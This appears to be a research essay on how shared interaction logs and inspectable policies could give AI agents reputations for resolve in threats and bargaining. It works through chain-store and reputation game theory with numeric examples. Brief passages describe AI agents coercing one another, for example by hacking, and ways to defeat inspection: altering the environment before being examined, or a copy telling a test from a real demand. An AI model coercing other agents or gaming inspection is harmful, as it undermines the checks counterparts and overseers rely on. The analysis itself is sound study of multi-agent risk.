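# Interaction logs and inspectable policies as sources of reputation between AI agents

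## Logs, policies and reputation for resolve

An agent has a reputation for resolve when others expect it to accept the losses from a conflict rather than give in to a threat. Governments worry about this kind of reputation, and so do companies that face ransom demands. The same concern arises for AI agents, meaning software systems that act for a person or an organisation with little supervision, once they bargain with and threaten each other. To guess how a counterpart will behave, an AI agent can read a record of what the counterpart did in earlier disputes or examine the procedure the counterpart uses to make decisions.

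If every future counterpart can read an agent's full interaction log, giving in once might invite demands from all of them, and the agent would then lose much more by yielding than the dispute at hand suggests. If a counterpart can read the agent's decision procedure directly, the log might hardly matter.

In a *confrontation*, one agent (the *challenger*) makes a demand backed by a threat, and another (the *target*) must yield or refuse. A *concession* is giving in, wholly or partly. *Resolve* is the willingness to endure the losses of conflict rather than concede. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example that one AI system might hack another to limit its resources or its capacity to operate. They think such coercion could become cheaper and more widespread if offensive cyber capabilities grow without a matching growth in defence.

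An agent can have a reputation for honesty without having one for resolve, and vice versa. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware works better when the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. A victim who pays is relying on the attacker's honesty. A reputation for resolve, by contrast, protects a victim whom attackers expect never to pay. Evidence that shared records keep traders honest therefore doesn't establish whether they also make targets refuse attackers' demands.

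### Credibility in a single encounter

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020), a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses *credibility* to mean whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says. Threats are hard to make credible because carrying one out usually leaves the threatener worse off, and by then the threat has already failed to influence its target.

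Clifton sets this out as a game with three moves. The threatener decides whether to make a threat, the target gives in or refuses, and after a refusal the threatener decides whether to carry the threat out. By then the threatener only loses by carrying it out, because the target has already chosen. A target that works this out will refuse, so the threat gains nothing. Game theorists call this solution a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is a best response at every point where that player might have to act, including points that play never reaches.

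So a threat should fail in a single encounter between rational agents if the threatener can back out. Clifton gives several reasons why it may still succeed. A threatener that has many encounters can become credible by repeatedly carrying out its threats. People also carry out threats that harm themselves, even when the theory implies that they shouldn't. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. People typically refuse unfair splits, even though they lose money by doing so. AI systems that have humans in the loop, or that pick up humanlike habits in training, might do the same. The threatener can also remove its own option to back down, or attach a penalty to it. Hammond and colleagues call this a *commitment*, and consider it credible only when others believe that the agent will follow through.

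A Soviet system from the Cold War shows why that last condition matters. The system, often called Dead Hand, was automated to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack had disabled the Soviet leadership. Leskelä's essay *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes in a footnote that the Soviet government apparently told outsiders little about it, which would have weakened it as a deterrent.

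### An example with numbers

Suppose a challenger demands something worth 4 to each side and has already bound itself to enter a conflict if the target refuses. In a conflict, the target would lose 7 and the challenger would lose 4.

| What happens | Target | Challenger |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge | 0 | 0 |
| Challenge, and the target concedes | −4 | +4 |
| Challenge, and the target refuses | −7 | −4 |

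In a single encounter, an ordinary target simply chooses the smaller loss. Once challenged, it would lose 4 by conceding or 7 by refusing, so it concedes. The challenger foresees this and makes the demand, because it would gain 4 by doing so and 0 by staying away.

The target would do better if it could announce in advance that it will refuse. A challenger that believed the announcement would expect −4 from making the demand and 0 from leaving the target alone, so it would leave the target alone. Both this outcome and the one in which the challenger demands and the target pays are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing only its own plan. Clifton finds the same two equilibria in a game with slightly different payoffs, and warns that the players may fail to settle on the same one. In that case the challenger threatens, the target refuses, and both take the losses in the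 bottom row.

But a challenger has little reason to believe the announcement, because once the challenge comes, keeping the vow leaves the target 3 worse off than breaking it. The vow is itself a threat that would hurt the target to carry out, so it has the same weakness as the threats in Clifton's three-move game. Binding the challenger has only moved the credibility problem to the target.

Things change if the challenger is unsure what it is facing. In game theory a player's hidden character is its *type*. Suppose that some targets are of a tough type, which never concedes whatever the cost, while the rest are ordinary. If the challenger puts probability $p$ on a refusal, a challenge earns it on average

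$$4(1-p) - 4p = 4 - 8p$$

which is positive only while $p$ is below one half. In this example a reputation for resolve is worth having once it pushes the challenger's estimate above one half, because it then saves the target 4. An ordinary target can try to earn that reputation by refusing today, at an extra cost of 3, and the attempt looks better the more future challengers will learn of it.

### What an agent did and how it decides

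A challenger can estimate $p$ from two kinds of evidence, logs and policies. A *log* is a stored record of what an agent did in past encounters, and a *shared log* is one that both the parties to the encounter and future counterparts can read. A *policy* is the rule, program or trained network that turns an agent's situation into an action. A policy is *inspectable* if a counterpart can examine all or part of it before acting.

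A log's strength is that it records real choices with real losses. A target that refused and lost 7 did something an ordinary target would not do in a single encounter. The reader can see this without understanding how the target works internally. The log also reflects influences outside the program, such as an owner who steps in at the last minute and pays.

However, a log covers only the situations that came up, and a new agent's log is empty. A series of refusals over demands worth 4 doesn't show what the target would do about a demand worth 40. Different policies can also produce the same log. A target that never concedes and one that refuses only while future challengers are watching will have identical records until the last confrontation.

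Scholars of international politics disagree about whether past concessions affect later challenges. Daryl Press studied European politics in the 1930s and Soviet-American relations in the Cold War, and found no evidence that leaders predicted their opponents' behaviour from earlier retreats. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo reject that view in *Revisiting Reputation*, arguing that past actions can influence what observers believe about a state's interests. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges than those that hold firm.

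In principle, an inspectable policy covers situations that never arose and so are missing from the log, and a counterpart can use it in the first encounter. In the example, a challenger that reads "refuse every demand" sets $p$ to 1 and stays away, while one that reads "compare the costs and take the smaller" sets $p$ to 0 and challenges, whatever the log contains. This is the basic reason to think inspection could displace reputation. An ordinary target whose past refusals have earned it a reputation for toughness would lose the benefit as soon as a challenger read its policy.

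All of this assumes that each agent acts on the policy it displays. In a toy case from Clifton, two robots read each other's code and then each press a button. Reading the code proves little unless someone can verify that its output determines which button the robot presses. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), reputation requires accurate monitoring and patient players, while code inspection can fail when a counterpart cannot examine all of the code or when someone modifies it afterwards.

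### Why AI agents raise the question

Human disputes leave patchy records, and nobody can directly inspect the rule a negotiator uses to make decisions. A software system, by contrast, can record its actions automatically, and its operator can easily copy the record to any number of counterparts. In principle, the operator can also share the system's code or weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that deal with each other across organisational boundaries, already recommends a mechanism that tracks an agent's past conduct and makes the history available to counterparties. It adds that this depends on persistent identity, because an agent could otherwise come back under a new one.

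Hammond and colleagues note that developers can easily duplicate AI systems and spread the cost of training over millions of instances. If many instances run the same policy, a concession by one is evidence about all the others, including those that have never faced a threat, whereas a single human negotiator's log is not evidence about strangers in this way.

Hammond and colleagues draw the same distinction between monitoring and reputation systems, which can show what an agent has done, and readable code, which might let others predict what it will do. They favour reputation systems for building trust without commitment devices that bad actors could misuse, but they call reputation "dual-use", since an agent could also become known for carrying out threats at a loss to itself. They expect this to be the less viable strategy in many cases, because the threatener has to take those losses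 and escape punishment later. They say little about the target, but observe that a state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists may sacrifice some lives now and save more over the long term through the reputation it earns. The target's extra 3 in the example reflects the same trade at much lower stakes.

Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mutual transparency through readable code had yet to find practical applications, although theorists had shown what it could achieve in program games, where each player submits a program that reads the others' programs.

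### How readable will such agents be?

Leskelä is more sceptical about readability. He defines an agent's *commitment ability* as its ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own. Early writers on AI safety often imagined advanced systems with elegant designs that similar systems could simply check. Leskelä thought it plausible that advanced systems would instead come out of large-scale training and be about as messy and opaque as human brains. They might even be worse than humans at showing what they intend, since independently trained systems lack the shared evolutionary history that adapted humans to social life. Clifton similarly worries that AI systems lack evolved signals such as credible signs of anger.

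Agents built on large trained networks fit this description, so the doubt about opacity should be taken seriously. The doubt about diversity seems weaker, because Leskelä acknowledges that agents might understand each other better if copies of agents or of their parts became common, and Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same underlying model may reason about one another more easily.

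Agents may also be able to inspect each other without reading code or weights. A reader of Leskelä's essay proposed that two networks could exchange code and run each other in invented scenarios, such as one with an opportunity for betrayal, and Hammond and colleagues likewise point out that the same code can run many times on different inputs. A challenger could present a copy of the target with a demand worth 4 and watch what it does. This seems more realistic than reading weights, but it works only if the copy cannot tell a test from a real demand. It also leaves Leskelä's other objection unanswered, that an agent could change something in its environment before it opens itself to inspection, and no examination of its internals would reveal the change.

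If policies stay hard to read, agents will judge each other by past behaviour instead. Leskelä accepts the standard result that a visible history gives agents a reason to keep their commitments, but doubts that it will be reliable when stakes grow over time. Most agents would prefer to be honest while little is at stake, whatever they plan to do later, and if one side may eventually wipe out the other, agents have fewer future encounters in which a good reputation would help them. One commenter replied that this problem partly corrects itself, because if honesty over small matters is weak evidence, fewer agents will use it as a tactic, which makes it stronger evidence again. The argument is about honesty, but it applies fairly directly to resolve, since even an ordinary target can refuse a demand to look resolute when refusing would do it little harm.

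Even perfect readability would not make confrontations safe, because timing matters. Clifton compares the situation to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each gains by visibly throwing out the steering wheel first. Transparency can discourage such early commitment, since a country that monitors its rival may detect a doomsday device while it is still under construction. It can also encourage early commitment, because a driver has less reason to throw out the wheel if the other driver cannot see it happen. Leskelä adds that a target has little reason to help verify a threat against itself and may decline to listen. A challenger could likewise ignore the target's policy until it has bound itself. If that policy turns out to be "refuse every demand", the challenger learns this too late to back down, and the two sides lose 7 and 4.

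## One target, many challengers and a perfect shared record

Suppose the target that loses 4 by conceding and 7 by refusing meets 20 challengers, one after another. Each challenger can make its demand once, gaining 4 if the target concedes and losing 4 if it refuses. Before deciding whether to make the demand, each challenger reads a perfect log of all earlier encounters. Game theorists found it surprisingly hard to justify the intuitive strategy of refusing the first few demands to deter later challengers. Their eventual solution is the best theoretical support for the claim that shared logs make conceding worse for the target. Unlike most research on reputation, it concerns resolve directly.

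### The chain-store paradox

Reinhard Selten published the puzzle in 1978 as a story about shops, and *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) retells it. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts both, and all the other competitors learn what happened. In Trockel's figures, the chain earns 5 in a town where no rival opens, 2 where it shares the market and 0 where it fights.

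Fighting looks worthwhile. If the chain fought the first seven rivals and this kept the next nine away, it would earn 45 from those nine towns alone, compared with 40 from sharing the market in all 20.

Selten's proof starts from the last town, where the chain has no later competitor to deter. It will therefore share, so the 20th competitor will open a shop whatever happened before. Fighting in the 19th town can't change that, so the chain will share there too, and the 19th competitor will also open. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier town, back to the first. For the target with 20 challengers, it implies that all 20 make their demands and the target concedes every time, losing 80 in total.

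Selten thought deterrence was the more plausible outcome, so he called the result a paradox. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) points out that even if the chain had fought every rival so far, the next one would still expect a peaceful response. The competitors are completely certain of the chain's motives, so they would learn nothing from even a perfect shared log of its past behaviour.

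### A small chance that the target is tough

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, overturned Selten's result by making the challengers slightly unsure about the target. In their model, there is a small chance that the target prefers fighting to conceding. Milgrom and Roberts independently reached the same conclusion using a different doubt. Fighting always hurts their target, but challengers suspect that it may be following a simple rule, such as fighting every time. This version suits software agents well because a program can be such a rule.

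Suppose every challenger initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the target is tough. If each challenger sees only its own encounter, it expects to gain $4 - 8 \times 0.1 = 3.2$, so all 20 still make their demands. An ordinary target can't build a reputation by resisting, because later challengers won't see it, so it concedes each time and again loses 80.

With a shared log, the outcome is very different. Kreps and Wilson show that a challenger with $n$ encounters left, its own included, stays away when its estimate $p$ that the target is tough satisfies

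$$p > 0.5^n.$$

The 0.5 comes from the payoffs in this example. A demand that was more tempting to challengers would replace it with a larger number.

The rule comes from working backwards again. The last challenger knows that an ordinary target will concede, so it stays away only if $p$ is above one half.

In the encounter before that, an ordinary target might refuse in order to influence the last challenger. If it always refused, the last challenger would learn nothing from a refusal and, with $p$ below one half, would make its demand anyway. If it never refused, a refusal would prove toughness, so the ordinary target would gain by refusing. In equilibrium it therefore refuses at random, at the rate where a refusal raises the last challenger's estimate to exactly one half. The overall chance of a refusal, counting both types of target, must then be $2p$. The second-to-last challenger stays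 away if this chance is above one half, that is, if $p$ is above one quarter.

One step earlier, a refusal only has to raise the estimate to one quarter, so the overall chance of a refusal is $4p$ and the threshold falls to one eighth. The threshold halves with each further step back.

With four encounters left, the threshold is 0.0625, below the challengers' estimate of 0.1. With three left, it is 0.125, above that estimate. The first 17 challengers therefore stay away, and the 18th makes its demand. An ordinary target refuses that demand one time in three. If it refuses, the 19th challenger's estimate rises to one quarter, and that challenger stays away three times out of four. Refusing leaves the target 3 worse off than conceding, but a three-quarters chance of saving 4 is also worth 3, so the target is willing to leave its answer to chance.

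Over the whole series, an ordinary target now loses 12 on average. The log and the doubt each achieve nothing without the other:

| Average total loss of an ordinary target | Challengers are sure it is ordinary | Challengers see a 10% chance that it is tough |
|---|---|---|
| Each challenger sees only its own encounter | 80 | 80 |
| All challengers read a perfect log | 80 | 12 |

The doubt can be much smaller than 10%. If the challengers put the chance that the target is tough at one in a thousand, the first 11 of the 20 still stay away. Kreps and Wilson also find that the result would be the same if a single challenger had 20 opportunities to make its demand, so in this model 20 challengers who share the log act like one challenger who remembers every encounter.

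The first 17 challengers never make a demand, so the target never refuses one and its log stays almost empty. The 18th challenger still puts the chance that the target is tough at 10%. The early challengers stay away because many encounters are still to come, which gives even an ordinary target a strong reason to refuse. This protection weakens as fewer encounters remain. If everyone expected an operator to retire its agent next week, the agent would have little protection, however clean its log.

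Trockel was not satisfied with this solution, because it adds a doubt that Selten's story left out. In his version, everyone is certain about the payoffs, but the chain secretly chooses its response before each competitor moves. Trockel argues that the chain's decision is really the same, because the response matters only if the competitor opens a shop. But the competitor now has to guess what the chain has already chosen, and past price wars become a reasonable basis for the guess. He concedes that the change makes deterrence only a little more plausible in a single encounter, but says it becomes more plausible as the number of encounters grows. The chain in his version resembles a software agent whose developer wrote its response to threats in advance.

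### What one recorded concession costs

A tough target never concedes, so a single concession proves to every reader that the target is ordinary. The estimate $p$ drops to zero, Selten's backward induction applies to the remaining encounters, and every later challenger makes its demand. Refusing a later demand doesn't help, because in Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium the challengers attribute the refusal to an ordinary target departing from its usual behaviour. Kreps and Wilson note that other beliefs would also support the equilibrium, as long as a refusal after a concession doesn't restore too much of the reputation.

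A simple count shows how the stakes grow. Refusing today costs the target 3 more than conceding. Each later demand that the refusal prevents saves 4. Suppose $m$ challengers are still to come, and a share $q$ of them read the log, believe it and act on it, so that they stay away after a refusal and make their demand after a concession. The target's gain from refusing is then

$$4qm - 3.$$

| Later challengers ($m$) | All act on the log | One in four acts on it | One in twenty acts on it |
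|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −2 | −2.8 |
| 5 | +17 | +2 | −2 |
| 19 | +73 | +16 | +0.8 |
| 100 | +397 | +97 | +17 |

The target loses 4 by conceding if nobody else learns of it, and 404 if 100 later challengers all act on it. Each later challenger who acts on the concession adds 4 to the loss, while the loss from refusing stays at 7. Refusing is therefore better once it deters more than 0.75 later challengers on average.

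The count is slightly too high because it assumes that a refusal deters every later challenger. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a refusal does not reliably deter the last three, so refusing the first of 20 demands gains 61 rather than 73.

The target must also care enough about later encounters. If it values each encounter at a fraction $d$ of the one before, refusing can be worthwhile only when $d$ is above 3/7, even with an endless line of challengers. Kreps and Wilson find that an ordinary target below that level gives in to the first demand. Milgrom and Roberts find more generally that a reputation is more valuable when a firm can use it more often and with shorter waits between uses.

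The share $q$ falls when challengers think their own case differs from earlier ones. Milgrom and Roberts cite the economist F. M. Scherer, who thought that fighting one rival might deter others if they saw the markets as similar enough and if managers extrapolated from past events. He added that very little was known about how often managers do that. Milgrom and Roberts reply that even fully rational rivals can be deterred if there is some doubt about whether everyone is rational. Similarity still matters in their model, because challengers suspect the target of following rules that repeat past behaviour only in similar circumstances.

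A challenger with an unusually large demand may disregard the target's past refusals of small ones, but it may equally disregard a small concession, such as a refund the target gave to end a minor dispute. If challengers treat each case separately, the target's refusals protect it less, but a concession also does it less harm.

Milgrom and Roberts mention real markets in which this kind of deterrence may have operated. Government studies early in the twentieth century found that shipping lines used "fighting ships" to undercut newcomers. Procter & Gamble fought fierce price wars with Maxwell House after bringing its Folger's coffee into the eastern United States, and Milgrom and Roberts think these may have been central to its decision not to enter the New York City market. They admit that in shipping it is hard to tell whether firms cut prices with future rivals in mind, so these examples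 are consistent with the theory but weak evidence for it.

A more serious objection, which Kreps and Wilson accept, is that the reputation in their model breaks easily and is valuable partly for that reason. If tough targets sometimes conceded, or if the log contained errors, one concession would no longer prove that a target wasn't tough. They also suspect that a theorist could get almost any outcome by choosing the right kind of small initial doubt, and they say that game theory offers no help in choosing it. A concession is so damaging in this model only because challengers specifically suspect that the target might never concede.

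### What challengers know about each other

Kreps and Wilson report that even a challenger who discovered that the target was ordinary could not ignore all this and make its demand. They credit the point to Milgrom, and Milgrom and Roberts work through an example.

In the example, a target faces two challengers in turn. The first knows that the target is ordinary. The target thinks the second is equally likely to know this or to be unsure. Refusing the first challenger lowers the target's payoff by 0.2, but if the second challenger is unsure, the refusal keeps it away, which raises the target's payoff by 1. On average the target gains $0.5 \times 1 - 0.2 = 0.3$ by refusing, so it would refuse. The first challenger foresees this and stays away, even though it knows the target is ordinary.

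Selten's argument therefore requires that everyone know the target is ordinary, know that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists call this *common knowledge*, and Kreps and Wilson consider it a very strong assumption for any real situation.

So a target's log can still matter to a challenger who has read its policy. Suppose one challenger privately reads the target's code and finds that it weighs gains and losses in the ordinary way. The target may still refuse if it counts the effect of today's answer on later challengers who haven't read the code. If the operator instead publishes the policy for everyone, and each challenger knows that all the others have read it, the situation is much closer to Selten's original assumption, and the target can no longer gain by pretending to be tough.

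### How much a patient target can count on

Kreps and Wilson derive their result for a particular game and have to exclude some strange equilibria, including one in which a refusal makes challengers think the target is less likely to be tough. Levine and Fudenberg prove a more general result in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (1989). In their model, one long-lived player faces a sequence of opponents who each play once but observe all earlier play. The player's *Stackelberg strategy* is the fixed course of action it would most like to commit to. In the example, this is to refuse every demand, because challengers who expected refusals would stay away and the target would lose nothing.

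Suppose the opponents assign some positive probability, however small, to the player always following its Stackelberg strategy. Levine and Fudenberg show that the player's payoff then has a lower bound that holds in every Nash equilibrium. As the player becomes more patient, valuing future encounters almost as much as present ones, this bound approaches the payoff the player would get if it could commit to that strategy.

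Kreps and Wilson's reasoning shows why such a bound exists in the example. A challenger makes its demand only if it thinks the chance of a refusal is at most 50%. Because a refusal was at most 50% likely, seeing one at least doubles the estimated chance that the target is tough. Starting from 10%, the estimate rises to at least 20% after one refusal, 40% after two and 80% after three, and at 80% nobody makes a demand. A target that refuses everything therefore faces at most three challenges and loses at most 21. This limit is the same for 20 challengers as for 1,000, whereas a target that always conceded would lose 4,000 against 1,000 challengers.

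Milgrom and Roberts calculate a similar limit for their model, and it grows slowly as the initial chance of an always-fight rule shrinks. With one choice of payoffs, a target that always fights faces at most 4 challenges if that chance is about one in a thousand, at most 9 if it is about one in a million and at most 14 if it is about one in a billion. They also allow for challengers whose alternatives are so poor that they would challenge even if they were certain of a fight, so no log can deter them.

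Levine and Fudenberg prove their bound for encounters in which both sides move at the same time. They have to modify it when one side moves first, because different strategies can then look identical from outside. A target that nobody challenges leaves the same log whether it would have refused or conceded. This does little harm in the example, since an unchallenged target loses nothing. It would matter more for a seller with a reputation for poor goods, who can't show good quality if nobody buys.

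Each challenger plays only once, so it has no reputation of its own to protect. A challenger that made demands of many targets would have one, because later targets could read its logs too.

### When challengers also have a reputation to protect

Kreps and Wilson study this with one target and one challenger who meet repeatedly, each unsure whether the other is tough or ordinary. A tough challenger gains from making its demand even when the target refuses, so it never backs off. A challenger that stays away once therefore reveals that it is ordinary, just as a target does by conceding once. Whichever side gives way first does badly for most or all of the remaining encounters.

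Neither wants to give up first, so they fight, each hoping that the other will concede. Economists call this a *war of attrition*. Suppose $m$ encounters remain. An ordinary target loses an extra 3 by holding out for one more, and saves about $4m$ if the challenger then gives up. For the target to be indifferent between holding out and conceding, the chance that the challenger gives up in the next encounter must be about $3/(4m)$. The challenger loses 4 in each fight and stands to win about $4m$, so by the same reasoning the chance that the target concedes must be about $1/m$. With 20 encounters left, these chances are roughly 4% and 5%. Each side is therefore very likely to hold out for another encounter, even though both may be ordinary and losing money.

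How such a war starts depends on the two reputations. Let $p$ be the chance that the target is tough and $q$ now be the chance that the challenger is. In a simplified version of the model where time runs continuously, and with the payoffs used here, the two sides are evenly matched when

$$q = p^{3/4}.$$

If the target has a 10% chance of being tough, the challenger needs about 18% to match it. A challenger that also has only 10% is in the weaker position, so an ordinary one sometimes gives up at once, just often enough that going ahead raises its reputation to 18%. This leads to the following outcomes:

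- The challenger backs off immediately with a probability of about 44%, and a fight begins with a probability of about 56%.
- In about one case in six, the two sides are still fighting halfway through the period.
- If both are in fact tough, nine tenths of the period passes before they are sure of it.

If the target knew that the challenger was ordinary, there would be no fight until the very end. Giving the challenger a small reputation of its own is enough to make conflict more likely than not. Milgrom and Roberts say that this two-sided model closely matches several features of the coffee war between Folger's and Maxwell House.

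Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, find a similar pattern when two sides bargain over how to divide something of value. Some bargainers are obstinate and never change their demands, and an ordinary bargainer can imitate one of them. In Kodritsch's (2012) slides on the model, *Theory Reading Group*, each player first picks an obstinate type to imitate and then either keeps up the act or concedes. Levin (2006), in lecture notes also called *Bargaining and Reputation*, compares the result to a war of attrition. Once both sides have taken up their positions, the exact order of offers no longer matters, as long as both can make offers frequently. This is useful for thinking about software agents, which might bargain under many protocols.

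The equilibrium in *Bargaining and Reputation* is unique and involves delay, which wastes part of what the two sides are bargaining over. The delay disappears as the probability of obstinate types goes to zero. In that limit, if there are many kinds of obstinate type to imitate, the two sides' shares are inversely proportional to their impatience, so a bargainer who is twice as impatient as the other gets one third of the total. In Kreps and Wilson's formulas, a fight also becomes less likely as tough types become rarer, but the decline is slow. The probability that a fight begins is 56% when each side has a one-in-ten chance of being tough, and about 18% when that chance is one in a thousand.

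A tiny doubt about whether the target would back down is enough to keep most challengers away if only the target has a reputation to protect. When both sides have one, very small doubts usually lead one side to give way at once, while larger doubts lead to more fighting. Shared logs could therefore increase conflict mainly among agents that others seriously suspect of being unable or unwilling to back down.

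Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave roughly like this. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran Abreu and Gul's game in a laboratory and introduced obstinate bargainers. The human subjects imitated their stubbornness, as the theory broadly predicts, though there were also signs that some people opened with accommodating demands instead. The experiment studied human bargaining, not the effect of a long public record of threats.

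A challenger's incentives depend on whether it will need its reputation again. Kreps and Wilson find that when identical challengers each appear only once, an ordinary first challenger nearly always stays away, because it has little to gain by pretending. A shared log of challengers' behaviour could remove that restraint by giving a challenger a reason to look tough to its next target. A model in which many targets and many challengers meet in random pairs would be the closest match to a large population of AI agents. Kreps and Wilson mention this case as interesting but do not analyse it.

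## When the record contains errors

If the log is perfect, a single concession proves that the target is ordinary. If the log contains errors, a recorded concession may be a recording error, and the target may have paid even when the log shows a refusal.

In economics, *monitoring* means what players can find out about each other's past actions. Monitoring is perfect if everyone sees those actions exactly, and imperfect if they see only signals that are sometimes wrong, such as log entries. It is private if each observer receives its own signal, so a target may not know what its next challenger has seen. Errors do little to stop a patient target from building a reputation for resolve, but they can stop that reputation from lasting.

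### Fifty entries from a noisy log

Suppose a tough target never concedes, an ordinary one concedes to 20% of demands, and each log entry is wrong 10% of the time. For a tough target, the log shows "refused" with a probability of 0.90. For an ordinary target, the probability is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74.$$

Each "refused" entry multiplies the odds that the target is tough by 0.90/0.74, or about 1.22, and each "conceded" entry divides them by 0.26/0.10, or 2.6. About five recorded refusals therefore offset one recorded concession, so a single recorded concession no longer ruins the target's reputation.

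But over 50 encounters an ordinary target typically collects 37 "refused" entries and 13 "conceded" ones. For a reader who began with even odds, the odds of toughness become

$$\left(\frac{0.90}{0.74}\right)^{37}\left(\frac{0.10}{0.26}\right)^{13} \approx \frac{1}{180}.$$

After 50 entries, a tough target typically has 45 of one kind and 5 of the other, which raises the odds that it is tough to about 56 to 1. By chance, about 7% of ordinary targets would still look from their logs more likely to be tough than ordinary.

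More errors mean that readers need a longer log to reach the same conclusion:

| Share of entries that are wrong | One "conceded" entry divides the odds of toughness by | Entries that typically cut even odds to about 1 in 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.6 | 12 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 50 |
| 30% | 1.3 | 355 |

A long log exposes a target that only pretends to be tough, even if many of the entries are wrong. The log is useless at every length only if the error rate is 50%. But this calculation assumes that the ordinary target keeps conceding at the same rate. A target that cares about its reputation would adjust its behaviour to what readers can learn, which leaves open whether it would still have enough reason to refuse.

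### Why refusing still pays

Fudenberg and Levine (1992) extended their earlier result on perfect records to noisy ones in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed*. Opponents still think the long-lived player might be committed to its Stackelberg strategy, but they now see only imperfect evidence of its past choices. If that evidence is good enough to distinguish the player's possible strategies over time, the earlier guarantee for a patient player generally still holds.

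Lecture slides by Wolitzky (2024), *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, explain why. If the player always follows the strategy, its opponents will very probably make only a limited number of badly wrong predictions about the evidence they will see. Wolitzky credits the economist Gossner with a short proof that their total prediction error is limited.

The same method works for the target that loses 4 by conceding and 7 by refusing. Suppose challengers initially put the chance that it is tough at 10%, and it refuses every demand. A challenger makes its demand only if it thinks a refusal is at most 50% likely. With 10% errors, it then expects the log to show "refused" with a probability of at most 0.5, when the true probability is 0.9. On a logarithmic scale, its average prediction error is at least

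$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37.$$

Since the challengers gave the tough type a 10% chance from the start, their prediction errors can't add up to more than $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ on average. The target faces at most $2.3/0.37 \approx 6.3$ challenges on average, compared with three under a perfect log, and its average loss is at most 44 rather than 21. Errors in the log roughly double the limit on the loss, but that limit still doesn't depend on the number of challengers.

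### Why the reputation may still disappear

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, looked at what happens to such a reputation after a very long time. Their main result needs three conditions:

- Every possible entry can follow every action, so no single entry proves what the player did.
- With enough entries, readers can work out any fixed pattern of behaviour from how often each entry appears.
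- Opponents have one best response to the behaviour the player is known for, and an ordinary player would do better in a single encounter by departing from that behaviour once they respond in this way.

Under these conditions, opponents eventually become certain that an ordinary player is ordinary. This happens with probability one in every Nash equilibrium, and both sides end up behaving as if they had known the player's type all along.

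This happens because a single lapse barely damages a very good reputation. Suppose the odds that a target is tough have reached 999 to 1. With a 10% error rate, one more "conceded" entry lowers them to 384 to 1, which wouldn't change any challenger's behaviour. An ordinary target can therefore concede this once and save 3. It has the same incentive whenever its reputation is strong, and over time the concessions show up in the log.

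Readers can't trust the target to resist the temptation to concede. If they were sure that even an ordinary target would always refuse, they would attribute every "conceded" entry to error and stop learning from the log. The target would then lose nothing by conceding. This reasoning fails with a perfect log, where nobody can mistake a concession for an error, and permanent reputations are then easy to construct.

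Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee and this result are compatible because they let different things grow:

| | Fudenberg and Levine | Cripps and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The initial chance of a committed type | That chance and the player's patience |
| What grows | The player's patience | The number of past encounters |
| Result | The player's payoff, counted from the first encounter, approaches what public commitment would earn | Belief that an ordinary player is committed falls to zero |

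For example, if a target values each encounter at 99% of the one before, the first 500 encounters make up more than 99% of its total payoff. A collapse in its reputation after that would hardly matter to the target, but it would matter to later challengers, who would know they faced an ordinary target. Cripps and colleagues argue that the long run also matters to outside observers, because they often can't tell how long a relationship has been going on.

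They also extend the result, under further conditions, to a long-lived opponent and to opponents whose actions nobody else observes. In *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), the same economists show that reputations also disappear when they are private, meaning that the player can't see what its opponent believes about it.

### A target that nobody challenges

The third condition makes the result fit honesty better than resolve. An honest seller gives up a gain from cheating in every sale, while a target with a reputation for resolve gives up nothing as long as challengers stay away. In the example, it is a Nash equilibrium of a single encounter for the challenger to stay away because the target would refuse, so the proof doesn't apply. The log also stops growing when challengers stay away. A target that starts with a 60% chance of being tough could keep them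 all away indefinitely, and observers would never learn whether it was pretending.

This protection depends on every challenger staying away, but Milgrom and Roberts's model includes some that no log can deter. If a few of these keep challenging the target, it has to take the extra loss of 3 each time, and the log records its responses. An ordinary target then faces the same temptation as the seller.

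News from outside the log can have a similar effect. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds such news to the chain-store game. At the end of every period, all potential rivals see a signal about whether the chain is tough or ordinary, even if no rival has opened a shop. For an AI agent, the signal might be a leaked message about its operator's policy on paying ransoms.

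An ordinary chain can still keep everyone away if the signals are weak and enough periods remain, but sufficiently informative signals prevent this by eroding any reputation it gains by fighting. Dilmé and Kolb find a threshold of informativeness, which depends on the cost of a fight, above which a small initial reputation no longer deters rivals, however long the series. The threshold stays finite even for an extremely patient chain. In the running example, a refusal is worthwhile only if its effect lasts long enough, despite the signals, to keep away at least 0.75 challengers on average.

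A partial look at the target's policy would also be such a signal, so inspection could weaken a reputation for resolve well before anyone could read the whole policy. As the signals become fully revealing, the model returns to Selten's original result.

Errors can also help a target. Wolitzky describes a patient target that keeps meeting the same challenger, who is also fairly patient. Under perfect monitoring, the challenger may learn that the target refuses demands, but still fear that the target would turn hostile as soon as the demands stopped. The challenger can't find out whether this is true unless it stops. Random errors lead both sides into situations they would otherwise have avoided, so the challenger gradually learns how the target behaves there too.

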